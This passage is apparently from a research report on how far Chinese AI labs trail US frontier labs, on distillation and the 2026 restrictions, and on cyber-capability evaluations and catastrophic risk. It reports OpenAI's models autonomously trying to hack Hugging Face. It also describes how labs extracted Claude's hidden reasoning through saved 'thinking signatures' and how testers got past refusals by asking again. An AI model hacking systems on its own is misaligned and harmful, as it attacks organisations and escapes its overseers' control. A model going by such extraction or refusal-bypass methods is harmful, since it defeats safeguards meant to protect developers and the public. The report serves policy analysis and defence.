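$h$ has to exceed five points if the lag is four months, and 15 if it is a year. Distillation shortens the lag, which makes overtaking easier, but it may also discourage the research that produces $h$.

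An *Economist* article, which the Hindustan Times reprinted in October 2026, describes an analogy that compares Chinese labs to a water-skier, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The analogy fits a lab whose $h$ is zero, but Chinese labs make some progress of their own, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning.

*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026), by the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues that the lag has been too steady since early 2025 for independent innovation to explain it. The institute thinks a cycle of a few months, from distilling a model to releasing a copy, explains it better. But a lab that only reproduced a rival's published ideas, without training on its outputs, would also trail by a steady interval. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the lag is steady because the difference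 in computing power has hardly changed.

### Ten times less computing power

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI considers three ways for a follower to make up for such a difference: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. Only invention can put it ahead, because the other two give it what the leaders already have. None of the three narrows the gap unless it helps the follower more than it helps the leaders.

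The leaders probably have an advantage in inventing new methods. AI labs use most of their computing power for experiments, so a lab with ten times as much can test more ideas. Some inventions also save more computing power the larger the model is. The leaders can also pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. However, limited computing power does push smaller labs towards efficient designs, and DeepSeek's GRPO spread well beyond China.

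Reproducing a method can be quick. A small academic team came close to recreating AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day it came out might need three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept improving. The leaders can also copy the followers, most easily those that publish their models.

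Training on a rival's outputs helps the follower much more than the leaders, who have no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold disadvantage by a factor of several but does not eliminate it. Epoch AI does not rule out that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could let a follower compete at the frontier.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the American labs' lead. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. If every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, distillation recovers two of the four doublings in that gap, so it would be worth about four times as much computing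 power. This agrees with Epoch AI's guess, but both estimates rely partly on the same evidence, DeepSeek's experiments with models distilled from R1.

According to the Hindustan Times article, researchers put the lag at three to six months, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly estimates that it could almost double without distillation.

The formula also leaves out the follower's own progress when the frontier stops. On these figures, if American labs stopped for two years, a Chinese lab 13 months behind without distillation would reach their level by its own work after about 13 months. It could then pass them, provided its progress did not slow once it had no new American ideas to follow. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) therefore separates homegrown capabilities from those that depend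 on the United States, for example through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. The present lag does not show how large each part is.

### ByteDance's decision

In July 2026, Zhang told Seed, ByteDance's AI division, to stop distilling any model ByteDance had not made, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. In a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost, he reasoned that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap and that truly surpassing the frontier would be difficult.

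The Information reported a different motive, which was to avoid angering the White House. ByteDance had already banned distilling closed models in 2023, so the new rule may have changed less than it seemed to.

Zhang's reported argument can hold even though student models sometimes beat their teachers. A lab that can quickly get training data from Claude has less reason to build its own data sources and training tasks, which it would need if it ever took the lead. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some labs distilled Claude instead of building independent infrastructure "just to be fast". DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, warned in July 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation.

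Liang's company, DeepSeek, is a partial counterexample. It invented GRPO and trained R1-Zero, and according to Anthropic it also distilled Claude on a large scale in 2026. This suggests that one lab can both distill other models and do original research, though DeepSeek has not ranked first on a broad index.

Zhang acknowledged that giving up distillation was causing ByteDance to fall behind. ByteDance can afford to sell weaker models for a while because it earns money elsewhere, but an independent lab such as Moonshot might lose its customers if it did the same.

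### How copying could help a follower overtake

Epoch AI also points out that catching up makes it easier to overtake the leaders later. Suppose a follower has 100 units of computing power a year and would need 80 to reach the leaders' previous level without distillation. If distillation cuts that to 20, the follower has 80 units left for its own research instead of 20. A leader with 1,000 units can still run many more experiments, so the follower needs better ideas or luck, but it has more computing power to search for those ideas.

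Lambert thinks fast iteration can put a student model ahead of its teacher, depending on when each is released, and cites Claude Sonnet and Opus. Timing matters because the best public model improves only when a new one is released. If the leaders release a model 7.5 points better every six months, and a follower matches each one four months later and adds two points of its own, the follower leads for two months out of every six.

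Taking first place becomes much harder for a follower when several leaders take turns there. Claude Opus 5 replaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of the Intelligence Index less than two months after Fable 5's release, so a follower that needed four months to match each model would never have been in front.

Lambert also doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese labs' abilities. In his February Interconnects article, he described it as a way to get more computing power, since accessing a banned model is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips. He expected limits on chip sales to have a much larger effect than limits on distillation.

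Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026 and concluded that they distill mainly because they lack good data. American labs have suppliers that pay engineers and consultants to produce training examples, but China has no full-fledged industry of such companies. They are easy to start, so Xu expects them to appear if the labs need them. Losing access to American models would then be a temporary setback. It would hurt independent labs most, because labs inside large companies can use data from the rest of the business.

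Xu says a student model can never be more capable than its teacher, but the experiments with reinforcement learning contradict this. His forecast does not depend on this claim, because he expects capable researchers to get ahead with or without a teacher model.

He also noted in mid-2026 that Anthropic had caught only independent labs. In September, Anthropic named Alibaba as the largest distiller it had ever measured, so even a very large company found Claude's outputs worth considerable effort to obtain. But by November, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were hiring experts to write questions and training data, according to CafeF's Vietnamese article *Anthropic và OpenAI chặn chưng cất dữ liệu* (2026). Xu had expected roughly this response.

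### If AI takes over more of the research

Automated AI research could speed up progress at the frontier, and a follower that stayed the same number of months behind would then trail by more and more points. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to benefit most, because they can run more copies of the best models. The gap could therefore widen even if the difference in computing power stayed the same. Leaders can also use a new model in their own research before they sell access to it.

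Followers can get some of the same help. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba used Claude to help build its reinforcement learning tasks and to research new model designs, and another Chinese company, SenseTime, used it to launch and monitor training runs. AI Under Heaven suggests that a lab able to distill a self-improving model would never need to copy again.

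That would require the leader to offer such a model to outsiders and the follower to have enough chips to run it at scale. According to the Hindustan Times article, researchers at Chinese labs have themselves suggested that self-improvement may depend on infrastructure that distillers will not have.

### The restrictions of autumn 2026

Anthropic's September report counted the exchanges with Claude that it attributed to five Chinese companies. Dividing by the length of each period gives the daily averages:

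| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The exchanges total about 190 million, compared with 16 million in Anthropic's February accusation. Not all of them became training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. These attributions come from Anthropic, which wants stricter rules against these competitors.

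The labs especially wanted Claude's full reasoning, which Anthropic hides. Claude instead returned a "thinking signature", a reference that Anthropic's system could use to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Anthropic responded by isolating reasoning more strictly between conversations and accounts, and by stopping new accounts from editing the messages that come before the reasoning. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* (2026) reports that since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts expensive.

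Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the company's new measures cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* (2026) makes clear that this figure covers only Claude's hidden reasoning, not everything it writes. The figure comes from internal evaluations, and Anthropic does not know how long the measures will work.

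Evidence from the other side fits the lower end of that range. According to CafeF, Chinese researchers told the technology site 36Kr that they now needed up to ten attempts to get data they used to get in one. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

Even a 99% cut might leave a follower with useful data. One per cent of Alibaba's exchanges would be about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the student models distilled from R1, although many would be unsuitable. ChinaTalk adds that hiding the reasoning protects programming skills less well, because the customer still sees Claude's commands and file edits. A follower can run the resulting code, keep what works and continue with its own reinforcement learning.

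Chinese labs also changed teachers. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to GPT-6 Astra. Its *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* (2026) reported that by December many developers were moving to Gemini. Distillation continued, though it had become harder and more expensive.

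### Fewer chips in the same months

The widely reported lag of nine months was a forecast. *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체* (2026), an article by the Korean broadcaster SBS News that relays reporting by The Information, traces it to an internal DeepSeek estimate that the lag could grow from between three and six months to nine months if American companies blocked distillation completely. Tom's Hardware appears to use the same figure.

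The measured lags show little effect from the new restrictions so far. Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is close to the average Chinese lag since 2023. But GLM-5.3 was already available in September, so most of its training must have come before the restrictions could have had much effect.

The United States tightened its chip controls before the effects of those restrictions were clear. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced that overseas data centres would need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than a certain amount of computing power. The rule took effect three days later, with a 90-day grace period for existing providers. According to SBS News, Moonshot had already withdrawn from a $150 million deal to use advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed its releases because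 it had less access to chips.

A disappointing Chinese model in early 2027 could therefore reflect fewer chips, less distillation or both. The two also interact, because a lab with fewer chips has more need of data generated on someone else's chips. Sources in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) disagree about why the gap narrowed. An American official says Washington sees distillation as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

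Comparing ByteDance with Moonshot and Zhipu could help separate the effects of the chip rule from those of the restrictions on distillation. All three face the chip rule, but if ByteDance's staff followed Zhang's instruction, it had already given up distillation in July. If ByteDance loses ground after November as quickly as the other two, chips are the more likely explanation. If Moonshot and Zhipu lose ground faster, the restrictions on distillation probably matter more. The comparison would be rough, because ByteDance is much richer and has data from its own products.

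### Predictions for 2027

If Chinese labs depend heavily on distillation, their lag should grow as they release models trained under the restrictions. If the blocking is complete, DeepSeek's internal estimate implies a lag of nine months, and the Institute for Progress's implies about 13. At 15 points a year, those lags mean gaps of about 11 and 16 points, compared with eight points for a lag of 6.5 months. Continued access to Gemini or another strong teacher would make the increase smaller.

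Epoch AI said in April, before the restrictions, that the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years. Its main reasons were export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production, so a wider gap in 2027 would fit its forecast even if distillation continued.

Xu's argument implies that the lag will grow for a time and then shrink as Chinese labs find other data, and that independent labs will suffer most. If Lambert is right that chips matter far more, the restrictions on distillation should have little lasting effect on their own. Neither writer forecasts a Chinese lead in 2027. According to Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China's growing technological ambitions* (2026), Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, thinks a Chinese company could lead within three to five years, though he too sees chip production as a main obstacle.

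Zhang accepted that ByteDance would fall behind at first, so a poor year would not prove him wrong. His decision will look better if ByteDance develops methods that its American rivals want to copy, and worse if it stays behind while labs that kept distilling move closer to the frontier.

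## Whether near-frontier models matter for catastrophic risk if they never lead

A model can be dangerous without being the best. If a certain level of skill is enough to help a terrorist make a pathogen, any model at that level is a threat, even if a better one came out six months earlier. Other dangers depend on who is ahead, and a follower that never leads matters much less for those.

### A fixed level of ability or a lead over others

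In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between frontier targets, which concern the most advanced systems at any given time, and fixed-capability targets, which concern a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid.

Catastrophic risks divide in much the same way. The risk of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival, depends on the gap between first and second place, while the risk that a model helps with biological weapons depends only on what that model can do.

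| Risk | What it depends on | What a follower adds |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | A fixed level of ability | More people who can get the help |
| Large cyberattacks | A fixed level, which rises as defences improve | More attackers, until defences catch up |
| Loss of control of an AI agent | A fixed level of ability | More developers and users who could lose control |
| Decisive strategic advantage | The size of the lead | A smaller advantage for the leader |
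| First use of a new weapon | Who has it first and is willing to use it | Little, unless the leader holds back |

Reaching a fixed level of capability also takes less computing power over time. Toner writes that it often takes only a couple of years for something that needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a high-end gaming chip. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, so governments had to watch more and more people to control it.

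### The months of exposure

Suppose the leader's model reaches a dangerous level in month 0 and a follower's model reaches it in month 5. The leader restricts access to its model, but the follower lets anyone download its own. If defences take 12 months to put in place and the work starts in month 0, they are ready seven months after the follower's release. In general,

$$\text{exposed months}=\max(0,\;D-L-W),$$

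where $D$ is the time the defences take, $L$ is the follower's lag and $W$ is the warning that defenders get before month 0. With three months' warning, the seven exposed months become four. Whether the follower ever overtakes the leader makes no difference to the result.

Defences also do some good before they are complete. If organisations become protected at a steady rate over the 12 months, 58% are still unprotected in month 5 and none in month 12. Added up, that is equivalent to about two months with nobody protected:

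$$\frac{(D-L)^2}{2D}=\frac{7^2}{24}\approx2.$$

If the follower trails by ten months instead of five, the exposure falls to about five days, about a twelfth of what it was, so even a few extra months are valuable. But the calculation probably understates the danger, because attackers can seek out the organisations that are still unprotected.

Toner calls the lag an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do. She suggests using it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. The buffer is longer if developers delay open releases or researchers forecast dangerous abilities earlier. In her view, the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun by April 2025.

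### How far followers trail in cyberattacks

The best measurements of this lag concern hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading Chinese open-weight models in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

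AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The models then attacked a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

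AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used only a few simulated networks, which nobody was defending. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

The timing of the comparison matters more, because both followers matched closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI says its result does not predict whether followers will reproduce those jumps.

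By October, the follower model GLM-5.3 had come close to GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in cyber abilities. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 on the cyber version of Epoch AI's index, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Barry describes the same result as a lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had meanwhile reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

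The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures a wider range of abilities. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, based on nine tests in five fields. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model had looked level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and kept some private. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but scored lower on a private programming test (44% against 60%) and on hacking puzzles (32% against 46%).

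### Kimi K3's hacking ability

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model tries to develop a working attack, and the best outcome is running arbitrary code on the target.

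| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that let the model run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full network attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 could be dangerous despite its low averages, because an attacker may need only one success. If one attempt in ten succeeds, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of taking over the network at least once. Hacking suits repeated attempts because the attacker can easily tell when one has worked. On a real network, however, failed attempts could trigger alarms, which carried no penalty in this test.

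K3's lag behind Mythos Preview depends on how reliable an attacker needs the model to be. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and K3 completed it once in July, about three months later. K3 was further behind in reliability and in writing exploits. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone directs it and gives it initial access. They call the results preliminary, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone.

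### Safeguards after distillation and open release

Much of the protection against misuse of a closed model comes from safeguards outside the model, since its developer can screen requests with separate classifiers, monitor accounts and ban users. A student trained on the model's answers acquires none of these safeguards. It can learn to refuse dangerous requests, but only if its own developer includes refusals in the training. Once the student's weights are public, users can often undo that training easily, according to AISI.

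The followers' safeguards did little to hinder the government tests. Kimi K3 cooperated with attempts to write exploits and attack networks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. These results show that the released models had weak safeguards, but not whether distillation weakened them. Testing that would require comparing students trained on the answers of a teacher with strong safeguards to similar models trained without those answers.

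Safeguards on the teacher might still limit what a student learns. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may be weak at hacking because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, which would leave Moonshot few such answers to train on. But K3 also did badly on the hardest level of FrontierMath, and Anthropic has no reason to block mathematics, so K3 may just be worse at very hard problems.

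Even if the explanation is right, the protection may not last. A program can check whether an exploit works, so a follower can use reinforcement learning to train its model to hack without any answers from a teacher.

There is much less evidence about biological weapons. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6%, according to a Chinese translation, on the site Huxiu, of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. But answering questions about viruses is very different from producing one in a laboratory, and the score doesn't measure how far R1 was behind the leading models. AISI also cautions against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

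### Defenders with the stronger model

If the leader gives its model to defenders first, they can repair flaws before followers can find them. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to 13 large American companies. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news article, summarizes a study of the results. Compared with 267 Chinese technology companies, the 13 disclosed about 120% more security flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. Compared with 26 large companies from outside China, the gain was only about 40%. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, so they may have differed from the rest in ways besides having access to the model.

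In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he thinks is about as capable, had caused little visible harm more than a month after its release. "Black October", a wave of serious security flaws in widely used software, followed. Lambert mostly stands by his view but says he is nervous about it, and that "fine" may have been the wrong word for a costly period of repairs.

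GLM-5.3 is not a fair test of what would have happened in April. When it came out, some defenders had been using Mythos Preview for about five months, and GLM-5.3 still scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index. If GLM-5.3 did little harm, one reason may be that the head start helped defenders.

A fix can also help attackers if it reaches users slowly. Software developers often publish a fix in their code before they send users the update, and the fix shows where the flaw is. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. Lambert points out that a hacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. But the more flaws the strongest models find, the more fixes a weaker model can exploit before users have updated.

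Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, after AISI's latest tests, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days". Many organisations cannot act that quickly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the head of the risk organisation SaferAI says that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week.

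Followers' models help defenders too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Such a model is useful to both defenders and criminals because they can run it on their own computers without sending anyone their data, and nobody can withdraw it in the middle of an attack.

### Whether the scores exaggerate the threat

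CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest that followers can be further behind than their developers' figures imply. In issue 465 of the newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) also notes some brittleness in Kimi K3 despite its exceptionally strong scores. A longer lag would give defenders more time, but it would not stop the follower from eventually reaching the dangerous level.

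Followers come closer in some independent tests. According to Mediafax, the testing company Vals had models break into two simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives, and a restricted OpenAI model completed 81%. In the harder case, where the attacker had to move from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek's model completed 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's completed 27. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek's for the price of one with OpenAI's.

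### Incidents caused by the leaders

The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to worry more about leaders than followers. It was arguably the most serious AI incident of 2026, and it came from a frontier developer's own models, which were acting autonomously, according to The Decoder. New abilities appear at the frontier first, so a leader is likely to be the first to lose control of an agent that has them.

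But followers reach the same abilities later, and each additional developer is another chance for something to go wrong. If one developer has a 1% chance of a disastrous loss of control in a year, and ten developers each independently have that chance, the chance that at least one of them does is 9.6%. Releasing the weights lets many more people run the model, and no developer can shut down all the copies. Toner doubts that adaptation would work as well against loss of control as against misuse, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

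It is harder to tell who is responsible for attacks by people using AI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but does not identify the models used.

### What followers might be able to do in 2027

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported a large advance at the frontier. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with much stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took control of it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

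The test has important limits. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and one of Windows' main protections did not work in the simulation. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The National Cyber Security Centre says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

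Even so, the dates are enough for a rough estimate of the exposure. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cyber capability, one would match it in March or April 2027. If defences take 12 months and work on them began in September, organisations would be exposed for five or six months. If most organisations began only when AISI published the result in December, they would be exposed for eight or nine.

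These estimates could easily be wrong. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured a general lag of only 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. However, the autumn restrictions on distillation and chips could lengthen it. If the Institute for Progress is right, blocking distillation completely would lengthen the lag to about 13 months, and defences that take 12 months would be ready in time.

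### Pressure on the leaders

A close follower may also make the leader less careful. A developer that is six months ahead can spend three extra months testing a model and still release it first, but a developer that is one month ahead would lose its lead by doing the same.

The leaders probably put more of this pressure on each other than the followers put on them. In October, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three points on Epoch's general index, a gap of two to three months at a pace of 15 points a year. If Chinese labs disappeared, each of these companies would still have two close rivals. An agreement among the three to slow down could relieve the pressure they put on each other, but not the pressure from a follower that stayed out of it.

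### If followers never take the lead

A follower that is always behind cannot gain a decisive strategic advantage, but it can still limit the leader's. On Zero Energy, a newer model succeeded every time and an older one never did, so a lead of a few months can be decisive for a particular kind of attack. Someone who fears one company or government gaining too much power may therefore want followers to stay close, while someone who fears terrorists and criminals will want them far behind.

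Measures that slow followers at the frontier can also fail against misuse. Toner thinks chip export limits could realistically reduce the number of developers able to train frontier models, but would be useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that restricting access is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, and that better defences are spread across society. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats restrictions and societal defences as complements. This fits the exposure calculation, in which restrictions lengthen the lag and preparation shortens the time defences take.

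The source of a follower's abilities matters less for misuse than for competition. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, Chinese labs may be less likely to take the lead than their scores suggest. But a criminal can use a model's ability to write exploits just as well if that ability was copied from another model.
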